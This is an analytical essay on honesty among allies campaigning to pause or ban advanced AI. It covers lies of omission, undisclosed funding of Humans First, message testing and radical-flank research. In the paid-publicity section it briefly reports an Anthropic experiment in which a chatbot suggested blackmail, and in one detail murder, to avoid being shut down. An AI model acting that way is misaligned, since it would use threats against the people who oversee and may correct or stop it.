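Allies who agree on an AI ban can still mislead each other about why they want it. Slowdown advocates may hide their hope that somebody will build advanced AI later. Permanent opponents may ask for a ban "until it is safe" when no proof of safety would satisfy them. Either group may use arguments it doesn't believe because those arguments persuade people. A campaign may also conceal who funds or runs it.

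Not mentioning a disagreement is different from lying. People lie when they assert something they believe to be false so that somebody else will believe it. A Christian who marches beside an atheist and never mentions God hasn't lied to him, and the atheist isn't relying on her to share his views. It is harder to judge someone who says only true things but knows that an ally has drawn a false conclusion from them and would leave if she corrected it.

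A San Francisco protest in March 2026 shows how useful it can be to leave specifics out of a demand. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, asked AI companies for a conditional pause without giving the technical details, which his supporters would probably have argued about. According to Understanding AI, about 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests of this kind. The omission could only have misled someone who assumed that Trazzi had a detailed plan that matched their own.

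### The case against tactical silence

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour set a much stricter standard in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They count hiding a belief as lying, whatever the motive, if it predictably leads people to believe something false. Leahy and Alfour led the AI company Conjecture. In 2023 they were angry with people in AI safety who privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop but campaigned for something milder because they thought a stop was infeasible. These people avoided outright falsehoods but kept quiet about wanting a stop so that politicians would take them seriously.

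The newest example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to hold back more capable models until it has certain safeguards. Leahy and Alfour thought many researchers praised these policies far more loudly than they admitted wanting a stop. This hurt everyone who did speak, because people kept telling the two men that they were a minority even within AI safety, and companies could use the moderates' words to make a moratorium look extreme. Leahy and Alfour argued that a stop would soon sound reasonable if funders, researchers and executives all said in public what they said in private. They conceded that the first people to do so would lose influence.

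The post singled out Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose group had promoted the policies, for "the loudest silence". Christiano replied in the comments that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if people built AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter doubted that the accused held the belief they were supposedly hiding. Many of them thought that well-enforced safety policies could bring the risk of catastrophe below 10%, or that pausing large training runs would achieve little while chips kept improving. If so, they concealed nothing by not saying "we should stop everything now", because that wasn't their opinion. Leahy and Alfour rely on private conversations with people they mostly don't name, so a reader can't tell how many of the accused this objection applies to.

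One of Christiano's colleagues objected to the accusation itself. He argued that nobody should allege bad faith without strong evidence, because once you treat someone's words as part of a hidden plan, you can't take them at face value and the discussion is over.

Leahy and Alfour's own side had not been fully open either. ControlAI was then campaigning anonymously against the same policies, and had hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London playing a clip of Christiano. It only later named its director on its website: Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. A commenter defended anonymous campaigning because it protects people from unfair retaliation. That is sometimes a good reason, but readers of a post demanding public honesty would have liked to know about the connection between ControlAI and Conjecture.

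Some readers answered that lies of omission are not lies. According to *On Lies and Liars*, a sequel to the post, one pointed out that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as nothing but the truth, and that the first promise would be unnecessary if leaving things out already counted as lying. The reader seems right about what "lie" means, but witnesses take that oath because the court depends on them for the facts. Allies also depend on each other for facts, though far fewer, and the most important is what would make each of them stop supporting the ban.

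The people who annoyed Leahy and Alfour were hiding how much they wanted AI to stop. Allying with permanent opponents tempts slowdown advocates to hide that they want the stop to be temporary.

### Whether slowdown advocates hide their hopes

Advocates of slowing AI mostly publish their aims, so permanent opponents who read what their allies write will not be misled. PauseAI says on its website that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, and the Future of Life Institute put a note welcoming AI's benefits directly above its call for a ban on superintelligence.

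Many allies won't read what a group publishes about its long-term aims. ControlAI's Campaign Statement gives no end date for its prohibition, and ControlAI expresses its enthusiasm for advanced AI under human control on a different page. PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders, whose members may never have asked what PauseAI hopes will happen after a pause. Some participants in the New Orleans meeting behind that declaration had not expected to see each other there, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the Secret Meeting That Led to the AI Political Resistance*. A person could belong to the alliance for years with a wrong idea of what her partners want, even though none of this is lying.

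A more serious charge concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. Effective altruists fund aid to poor countries and much of AI safety research. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp, calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism".

She starts with the Extropians, a libertarian subculture of the 1980s and 1990s whose members wanted to speed up technology and escape human limits, including death. By the late 1990s other transhumanists, including Nick Bostrom, saw this reputation as a liability. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, wrote a strategy document advising the movement to stress safety, fairness and government oversight if it wanted public support. A year later Bostrom published an argument about "astronomical waste", concluding that reducing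 the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. He estimated that colonising nearby galaxies one second earlier could make room for more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. That seems to be a reason to hurry, but extinction would lose all of those lives.

Bostrom's list of existential risks also includes anything that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, so a permanent ban on advanced AI could count as one of the disasters he wants to prevent. Gleiberman describes the strategy as inoculation, in which people admit a technology's dangers early to protect the plan to build it.

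She is right that several founders of AI safety wanted a transhuman future, and a permanent opponent would want to know it. But her evidence consists largely of papers and strategy documents that the transhumanists published themselves, which counts against her charge that the movement is a Trojan horse. She could answer that the public hears about poverty relief and never reads the papers. Inoculation is also a much more plausible motive for demanding safety rules than for demanding a halt. Someone who only wanted to ease the way for superintelligence would be taking a strange risk by calling for an open-ended ban. However, a sincere transhumanist who accepts Bostrom's reasoning could support a very long pause, because delay does so little harm compared with extinction. Such a person would be an honest ally until they thought AI was safe, and an opponent after that.

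Nobody seems to have answered Gleiberman directly, but Noahpinion's *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture* disputes part of the lineage. It traces the rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky, back to the Extropians, but treats effective altruism as a largely separate movement that joined the discussion of AI later. On this account, many of the first people to worry about AI do have that ancestry, but effective altruists don't. A defender of effective altruism interviewed by Roytburg (2025) describes its concern with the far future more modestly, as doing more to prevent nuclear, biological and AI disasters for which the world isn't prepared. Many people can agree with that aim without wanting to colonise space.

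Joe Allen of Humans First had more reason than most to feel deceived, since he regards transhumanism as a rival to Christianity, but he joined forces with AI safety researchers anyway. He told Transformer, in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that transhumanist ideas are all too common among the Silicon Valley leaders behind the AI boom, and he had already written a book on the subject. Whatever his partners left unsaid, he can't have been surprised that people around AI hold these views.

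### Whether permanent opponents say "until safe" and mean "never"

There is no well-known case of an AI campaigner telling allies that a proof of safety would satisfy her while telling supporters that nothing would. The prominent permanent opponents have been open about their views. Stop AI says that control is impossible, and Johnnie Moore stated his moral objection to superintelligence in the announcement of the Statement against it. Krauthammer and Meilaender, who served on President Bush's bioethics council, likewise admitted in print that they hoped to extend the moratorium on cloning research, and the members who wanted only a pause still voted with them.

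Permanent opponents also have little need to lie, because they can sincerely sign the Statement on Superintelligence as it is worded. They would mislead an ally only by letting the ally believe that a scientific consensus would change their minds.

This kind of deception is hard to prove from behaviour. A campaigner who demands another year of tests may be stalling, or she may have found a real gap in the evidence. Morishita's complaint that opponents of whaling kept adding conditions is consistent with either explanation. The campaigner may also misunderstand her own motives. She could believe that she objects to superintelligence because it is dangerous, and discover only once the danger has gone that she disliked the idea all along.

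### Arguments that campaigners do not believe

Water use is probably the argument that slowdown advocates are most tempted to make despite doubting it. Press reports of local opposition to data centres cite it more often than any other reason, according to a Heatmap analysis quoted in Understanding AI. The newsletter calls the problem greatly exaggerated, since data centres use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure, and it reports that some AI safety advocates agree. The complaint about electricity is sounder, because data centres use a lot of it and the cost of upgrading the grid is sometimes added to everyone's bills.

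National comparisons don't settle every local dispute, because one large new user might strain a small town's water supply. But an advocate who thinks the water argument is false for a particular town and repeats it there to win over the planning commission is lying to the residents.

There is little evidence that AI safety groups do this often. More commonly, advocates stand beside people who sincerely make such arguments and don't contradict them, which can be uncomfortable. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears human extinction from AI, went to the London march of February 2026 and thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb", according to Understanding AI. His attendance had added to a show of general hostility to big technology companies that he didn't share, and he didn't feel that the other side was cooperating with him.

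Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who opposes slowing AI, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction. But he accuses campaign organisations of testing messages on the public and choosing whichever ones turn people against AI. He cites a study by a British group in which talk of extinction largely failed to persuade people, while messages about AI in warfare and harm to the environment worked better. Messages about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, likewise found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI.

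A message test measures what persuades the audience, not what the tester believes. A group can sincerely worry about extinction, unemployment and autonomous weapons, and lead with whichever of these its listeners care about. Ng himself finds AI in warfare alarming. He also looks at whether a group's position is consistent, which is a better test. Suppose campaigners give water use as their only reason for opposing a data centre, and the builder switches to a cooling system that needs almost no water. If they still object just as strongly, water was probably not their real reason. Ng also says that oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear power, with disastrous results, but he offers no evidence for this.

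One reader of Leahy and Alfour's post described a milder version. After talking with people in AI policy for a grant review, the reader guessed that many of them warned officials about AI-designed bioweapons although they feared an AI takeover more. The reader did not call this lying, because these people believed the bioweapons risk was real too. But officials who heard only the more respectable worry would underestimate how alarmed their advisers were.

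Paid publicity makes it even harder to tell what anyone believes. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce media about AI safety, and ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. Its star, Hank Green, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it silly to expect AI to kill everyone. Another YouTuber, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, so Spartz may well have believed his title, but he evidently also chose it to attract viewers.

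Allen comes closest to admitting that he used an argument he doubted. He told Transformer that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin. He thought the warnings of the "doomers", as he calls them, were perhaps exaggerated but compelling enough to build a social movement on.

### Humans First

That movement became Humans First. Its founders said little about its origins, which caused more trouble than any disagreement about the future of AI. Allen had been summarising his views as "Humans First" since at least May 2025. That year he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, and he says they began planning an organisation together that summer. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, registered it in California in January 2026. According to Transformer, the Center's staff asked other campaigners who could lead the conservative half. One of them recommended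 Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the progressive half.

About 75 people attended the group's town hall in Manhattan in March. Spitfire News reported that the audience leaned liberal and that all three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising, while Allen sat silently in a back corner. Almost everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. The organisers mentioned only briefly, in answer to questions, that they supported Florida's bill on children's chatbots, which would probably require users to prove their age with identity documents. They stressed that the group was nonpartisan, and its social media accounts were full of Trump supporters. A curious person could have found any facts the organisers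 left out, but they kept their audience away from a subject on which it might have disagreed with them.

They also answered reporters' questions about money. An organiser told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group. Jeremy Ornstein, a former climate campaigner who opened the meeting, confirmed this in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. He added that the Center had made an initial loan, which the group would repay from donations.

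#### The astroturfing charge

Half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, shared an article from The Dossier. More than 21 million people viewed the post, according to NBC News, and Elon Musk called the article troubling. Its writer, Jordan Schachtel, accused Humans First of astroturfing, or disguising an organised and well-funded campaign as a spontaneous public movement. He argued that effective altruists could not win over conservatives in their own name because their donors were progressives from around San Francisco. He said they had therefore built a populist front and recruited Allen to make it credible. He pointed out that the group's website did not mention its founders, and claimed that the group's real purpose was censorship.

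Schachtel is right about the founders. According to a Fox News Digital review cited in Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), incorporation records list staff of the Center for AI Safety as the group's first employees. Townhall is as hostile as The Dossier, but Ornstein's account and Transformer's reporting agree with it on this point.

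Nobody has published the size of the loan or traced where the money came from. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, backs a foundation called Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has its roots in effective altruism. The foundation gave the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that Moskovitz had not donated to the Center for several years and that Humans First had taken no money from him. That could be true even if some of his earlier donations paid for the loan. Kremer told Transformer in the summer that her group had not yet repaid the loan, and declined to say how large it was. The group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders.

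Both main accounts come from interested parties. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action on policy, and the Innovation Council promotes Trump's plan to win the AI race.

The claim that conservatives in the group were dupes is weak. Allen had attacked transhumanism for years before he met anyone from the Center, and he told NBC News that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. Even The Dossier conceded that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's suspicion of AI might be genuine, and complained that the organisers had "harvested" it. The claim about censorship has less support. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that in May 2026 more than 60 Trump supporters signed a Humans First letter asking for a mandatory government review of the most powerful models before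 release. A government could abuse such a review to control what chatbots say, but that doesn't show that anyone designed it for that purpose.

Critics also questioned whether Humans First's protesters were real. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that a photograph of them was AI-generated. Footage that Fox News reviewed showed small crowds at five of the group's protests in July. A reporter for Transformer found more than 30 people at another protest, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, opposing a local data centre in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Few of them knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

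"Astroturf" is about half right. Professionals from an established organisation set up a group that presented itself as a movement of ordinary people, and did not advertise their part in it. But the anger in Kenilworth was real and didn't depend on them. The founders were lying by Leahy and Alfour's definition, because a visitor to the website would predictably get the wrong idea, but probably not by the ordinary definition, since they told the truth when reporters asked. The Center did not help its case by declaring on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", because it had accepted over $10 million from a foundation with roots in effective altruism.

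#### The split, and a second campaign

In April the two halves separated. Humans First became a conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair, and the progressives were to form their own. Kremer said that left and right use different language and that activists need to trust the people they work with. In Transformer's view, the attacks over funding also played a significant role. The Dossier said the split proved it right, because the same people would now run two fronts. The split doesn't prove that, because partisan activists who had trouble working together would have separated too. McCoy left, and so did Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties.

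A similar question soon came up about Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched on 28 August 2026 to organise walkouts at more than 100 American colleges. It wants AI paused and put under public control. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the campaign offered organisers $2,000 a week and named no donors on its public pages. Ornstein was working for both Irreplaceable and the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators said the campaign originated at the Center. Protos doesn't know who pays for it. But after the row in March, people around the Center had good reason to expect the question, so it is harder to excuse them for leaving it unanswered a second time.

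Some of the newer accusations go well beyond their evidence. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated campaign behind the calls for a slowdown in the summer of 2026, including an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies. It cites shared funders, former jobs, political donations, and one organiser's account on an effective altruist forum, held since 2015. These details show that many of the letter's promoters knew each other and drew on the same donors, but not that anyone told the employees who signed it what to think.

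### What exposure costs each partner

Conservative allies risk losing access to other conservatives. Kremer was valuable to the campaign because of her standing with Trump's supporters, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites sources familiar with the administration who said that nobody in Humans First had any access or influence in the White House. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that its members had supported Trump from the beginning and that Trump would come to understand what his base wanted. The story about its founders may not be the main reason for the snub, since Humans First also campaigns against the data centres that Trump wants built.

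Not all conservatives regard liberal money as disqualifying. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a right-wing watchdog, wrote in 2021 that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with a conservative organisation accepting it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. He worried about groups that changed their politics after taking the money. Humans First might therefore have survived if it had announced on its first day that the Center for AI Safety had paid to start it. Schachtel would still have attacked the group, but the funding would already have been public.

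Concealment harms slowdown advocates in a different way, because suspicion spreads to people who had no part in it. According to Noahpinion, a memo circulated in the White House in September 2026 that blamed effective altruism for building "the AI-doom pipeline" and mentioned its interest in rights for digital minds. A researcher who asks a Republican senator for a safety law now has to expect questions about both. If a campaign had also hidden from religious allies that its leaders hoped for superintelligence, that would have been far more useful to the memo's case than an undisclosed loan.

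A permanent opponent caught pretending to accept a safety test might lose the support of the researchers who work on the test. Philip Hammond resigned as chairman of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee in protest at governments' disregard for its advice. AI researchers might go further and stop helping a coalition they thought would never lift its ban. The deception would also hurt other permanent opponents, because slowdown advocates would be less willing to believe the next person who asked for a ban "until it is safe".

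Local protesters have the least to lose. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the protest in Kenilworth, learned from a journalist only that day that Kremer had helped to organise the January 6 rally. Some progressives had already written to her, worried about marching with a conservative group. She told Transformer that she was focused on opposing the data centre, and the march went ahead.

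## How radical allies affect a movement's credibility

An ally can damage or improve a movement's reputation without deceiving anybody. Sociologists have mostly studied this in campaigns for civil rights, animals and the climate, and they describe two opposite "radical flank effects". In the first, a radical group makes a moderate one look sensible by comparison. For example, someone furious with protesters who block motorways may warm to campaigners who only write to Parliament. In the second, the public treats the radicals as typical of the whole movement and likes the moderates less.

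A group or activist can be radical in aims, tactics, or both. Permanent opponents of AI all have radical aims, but only some use radical tactics. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and blocks doors in protest, while Joe Allen of Humans First objects to superhuman machines on principle but campaigns by ordinary means. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the March 2026 San Francisco protest for a conditional pause, has moderate aims, but the journalist Farahn Morgan reports that he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters in September 2025.

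### Donations to the civil rights movement

Waging Nonviolence (2022) credits the sociologist Herbert Haines with coining the term "radical flank effect". In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, he compiled what seven American civil rights organisations received from outside donors between 1952 and 1970. The donors included churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. The most moderate organisation was the National Urban League and the most radical was the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

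The moderates' income generally rose from 1957 onwards, while the two most radical groups received less after 1965. This suggests that white donors did not punish the whole movement for what its radicals did. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income. He also argued that they had helped to win the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed during a racial crisis and which met long-standing demands of moderate organisations.

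His data were poor. The political scientist Mary Nell Morgan (1990) points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46% of the income figures were missing or estimated. The seven groups do not include the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, who alarmed white Americans most. Donors may also have given more because civil rights had become the biggest story in the country. Or the causation could run the other way, with radicals turning to drastic tactics because moderates are already getting the attention and money.

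### Radical tactics and radical aims

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by running experiments that tested tactics and aims separately. In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. The researchers randomly varied the description of the first group. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals, and it pursued that aim either with marches and teach-ins or by blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for each group on a seven-point scale.

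| Description of the first group | Average support for the first group | Average support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful tactics | 3.94 | 5.01 |
| Radical tactics | 2.99 | 5.25 |
| Moderate aims | 4.46 | about 5.11 |
| Radical aims | 2.53 | about 5.15 |

Radical aims did the most damage to the group that held them. They barely changed support for the moderate group, while radical tactics raised it by about a quarter of a point.

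The second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, showed the same result more clearly. When the first group damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars, support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to sign its petitions or attend its events rose from 49 to 53. The first group's demands had no significant effect on any opinion of the moderates, whether it wanted to phase out fossil fuels from cars and heating over fifteen years or end all use of them within one year. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly, and the radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies in general.

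In both experiments the moderates' gain was small, about a seventh of the typical difference between participants' ratings. The design probably exaggerated the gain, because participants read about the two groups within a few minutes, which invites comparison. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that people who hear about the groups weeks apart might be more inclined to lump them together.

These experiments offer little support for some campaigners' hope that permanent opponents of AI will make advocates of a slowdown seem moderate. On this evidence, a permanent opponent who lobbies politely would neither help nor harm PauseAI's image much, while one who destroys property would improve it. Slowdown advocates have other reasons to avoid people who destroy property.

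A later pair of experiments had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), participants read fictional newspaper articles about environmental protests. Among 485 people in Britain, the presence of a violent group increased support for a peaceful group protesting about the same university's catering. Among 455 Americans who read about an anti-fracking movement, violence mainly reduced support for the violent group. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* notes that the American article also described the two groups as once united and later split. PauseAI and Stop AI have the same history, so the less encouraging American result may fit them better. But the experiments also differed in country and cause, either of which could explain the different results.

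### Motorways, soup and Last Generation

Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had the polling company YouGov survey a representative sample just before the blockade and the same people again just after it. 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

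The blockade coincided with COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which could have raised support for every environmental group. The researchers reply that if the conference explained the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth, awareness should also have gone with support for climate policies, and it didn't. That is a fair answer, but people who followed the protests may still have differed in some other way from people who didn't. After Ostarek and colleagues published the finding in a journal in 2024, Social Change Lab wrote in Big Issue that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth. The survey can't quite establish that. Asking about the two organisations side by side may also have created some of the effect.

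There was also a weak sign of polarisation, though the researchers were unsure of it. As people became more aware of Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies more, and those who didn't tended to support them less.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes in German news media* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. After a month with more coverage of the blockades, articles became friendlier to Fridays for Future than coverage of its own marches would have predicted, and so did comments at left-leaning outlets. Comments at right-leaning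 outlets became more hostile. Over longer periods these patterns disappeared, and the only effect was a negative one in comments at left-leaning outlets.

People who comment on news stories are not typical citizens, and Simpson and colleagues found no difference between the parties. But the participants in Simpson's study read neutral descriptions, while Germans on the right read hostile newspaper coverage of real blockades, which is closer to how most voters will hear about an AI protest.

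Several studies have found that drastic tactics damage the public's view of the activists who use them. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, report that 16% of the British public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. The figure was 33% among Labour voters and 4% among Conservatives. They found no sign that the group had turned people against climate policy, and they consider its effect on the rest of the climate movement unsettled. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists but not from the cause.

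Other research suggests that radical acts can reduce support for the wider movement. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes experiments in which conservatives who read about activists blocking an abortion clinic became less supportive of the anti-abortion movement, although they shared its aim. Dasch and colleagues cite research in which Green parties won fewer votes in places near an act of environmental sabotage. Votes are better evidence than stated attitudes, and presumably few of the candidates were involved in the sabotage.

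### The difference an alliance makes

These studies concern radicals and moderates who belong to separate organisations. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly to reverse, if opponents persuade people that the two groups are really one. A formal alliance makes that much easier, because a joint agreement gives the public a reason to stop separating moderates from radicals.

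The figures from the animal rights experiment allow a rough estimate of how much association it would take to cancel the benefit. Radical tactics gained the separate moderate group 0.24 points of support and cost the group that used them 0.95. Suppose that after an alliance a share *s* of the public judges the moderates as harshly as it judges the radicals, and everyone else goes on making the favourable comparison. The moderates lose overall when

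0.95*s* > 0.24(1 − *s*)

which happens once *s* exceeds about 0.2, or one person in five. An alliance with a peaceful group that has radical aims looks worse still, because the moderates start with almost no gain to lose, and radical aims cost the group that held them 1.93 points.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Most people who hear about an alliance will not transfer their whole opinion of one partner to the other. Ending all use of animals is also likely much less popular than banning superintelligence, which three in ten of the Future of Life Institute's respondents said should never be developed. An ally who wants only a permanent ban on superintelligence may do very little damage to slowdown advocates' credibility. Stop AI's full programme, which would ban all AI-generated text and pictures, is closer to the animal example. The estimate also leaves out what allies bring besides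 their reputation, such as volunteers, money and votes.

Opponents will allege an alliance whether or not one exists. When the Labour Party promised to stop issuing new oil and gas licences, the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had called the group pathetic, which did not prevent the accusation but must have made it less convincing. Despite the accusation, a Labour government later kept the ban on new licences.

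The public also pays less attention to demands than campaigners do. Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people in July 2023 what Just Stop Oil wanted, after more than a year of intense publicity. Only 17 knew that it opposed new oil and gas projects and was not asking everyone to stop using fossil fuels at once. If that is typical, few voters will notice that PauseAI's proposed ban, unlike Stop AI's, has an exit condition, and they are more likely to notice which group chained a door shut.

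### Stop AI's short history

Stop AI's founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI. Reichstadter was an experienced protester who had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion. According to Farahn Morgan, both founders wanted to use civil disobedience against AI companies, which PauseAI does not allow, so they formed Stop AI in 2024.

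Members of Stop AI have blocked office entrances and chained doors, and they treat the resulting prosecutions as publicity. In November 2025 an investigator climbed onto the stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena. Stop AI said its public defender had summoned Altman to testify at the trial of members who had blocked OpenAI's door. It said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI. In February 2026 Reichstadter and another member were still awaiting trial over protests at OpenAI a year earlier.

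By then neither founder was running the group. Reichstadter had left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and in September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters that lasted 30 days. That autumn the members elected Matthew Hall as leader. Protesters had previously chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die", but Hall thought people who get too scared shut down, and he began to broaden the message. Kirchner, apparently frustrated by this change, stormed out of a planning session in November.

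An agreement with a group like this may not outlast its leadership. Stop AI attracted people who found PauseAI too cautious, and within two years some of them found Stop AI too cautious as well. If a slowdown advocate had agreed with Hall on lawful protest, the agreement would not have bound Reichstadter, who was by then acting independently. Newspapers would probably have kept linking him to the group he had helped found.

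PauseAI has refused to work with Stop AI, so the public can compare two separate organisations, as the experiments favour. More than 80% of British adults had heard of Just Stop Oil, but most Americans have probably never heard of Stop AI, in which case it can't yet make other groups look moderate by comparison.

### The attacks of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first man, over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued.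 Nobody was hurt in either attack.

The man accused of the first attack had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over the previous couple of years. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) quotes a post in which he accused AI executives of "gambling with your future and the lives of your children". Its author adds that she doesn't know exactly what motivated any of the attackers. His posts express a fear of AI, but they don't establish a motive for the alleged attack, and they aren't evidence about the other two suspects.

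PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Most other prominent people in AI safety also condemned the attack, including some of Altman's harshest critics. News reports still linked it to PauseAI, which forbids even peaceful lawbreaking, through the group's open chat forum. Refusing radical allies can't fully protect a movement from such links, because anyone can post in a public forum and journalists can truthfully report it.

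The Center for AI Safety cut ties with John Sherman, a former television producer, solely over things he had said. A little over two weeks after it hired him to run its public engagement, podcast clips emerged in which he had called burning down AI laboratories a fitting response to the AI race. The Center announced that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. His main concern is extinction, so inflammatory talk also comes from people within AI safety, not only from outsiders the movement might recruit.

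Strangers on the internet were much less shocked by the attack on Altman's house. One Instagram user asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail, and others made jokes. People who choose to comment may not resemble voters in general, but an AI safety researcher and an angry Instagram user evidently disagreed about what discredits a movement. jasmi.news also describes an attack in Indiana that month. A councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Opponents of local construction might therefore bring the same danger to a coalition as people who fear extinction.

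Campaigners disagree about whether a larger coalition would make violence more or less likely. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that the climate movement grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. jasmi.news calls violence an expected consequence of telling the whole country about AI's dangers, especially in inflammatory language. Both could be right if publicity frightens a few unstable people while organisation calms many others. If organisation does help, that is a reason to bring permanent opponents of AI into a coalition with rules of conduct instead of leaving them to act alone.

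### Voters, officials and people inside the companies

The best available evidence is about voters, and it is indirect. It suggests that a separate radical group does moderates little harm on average and may help them slightly, except perhaps among people on the political right. There seems to be no experiment on AI groups, but one would be easy to run. Researchers could describe PauseAI to some participants by itself, to others alongside Stop AI, and to the rest as Stop AI's formal partner. Comparing the last two groups of participants would measure any harm from the alliance itself, which the climate and animal studies did not try to measure.

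The evidence on how officials react to radical allies is only anecdotal. Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the institute's offices in February 2026, so their reputation for wanting an open-ended moratorium did not put him off. Seven months later he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In Britain, Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil's conduct to justify tougher protest laws, while Labour kept the policy the group had demanded. In both countries, politicians seem to have reacted largely in line with their existing sympathies. A radical ally may therefore do little harm to a campaign's standing with friendly officials but a lot with hostile or undecided ones, whose votes it might need.

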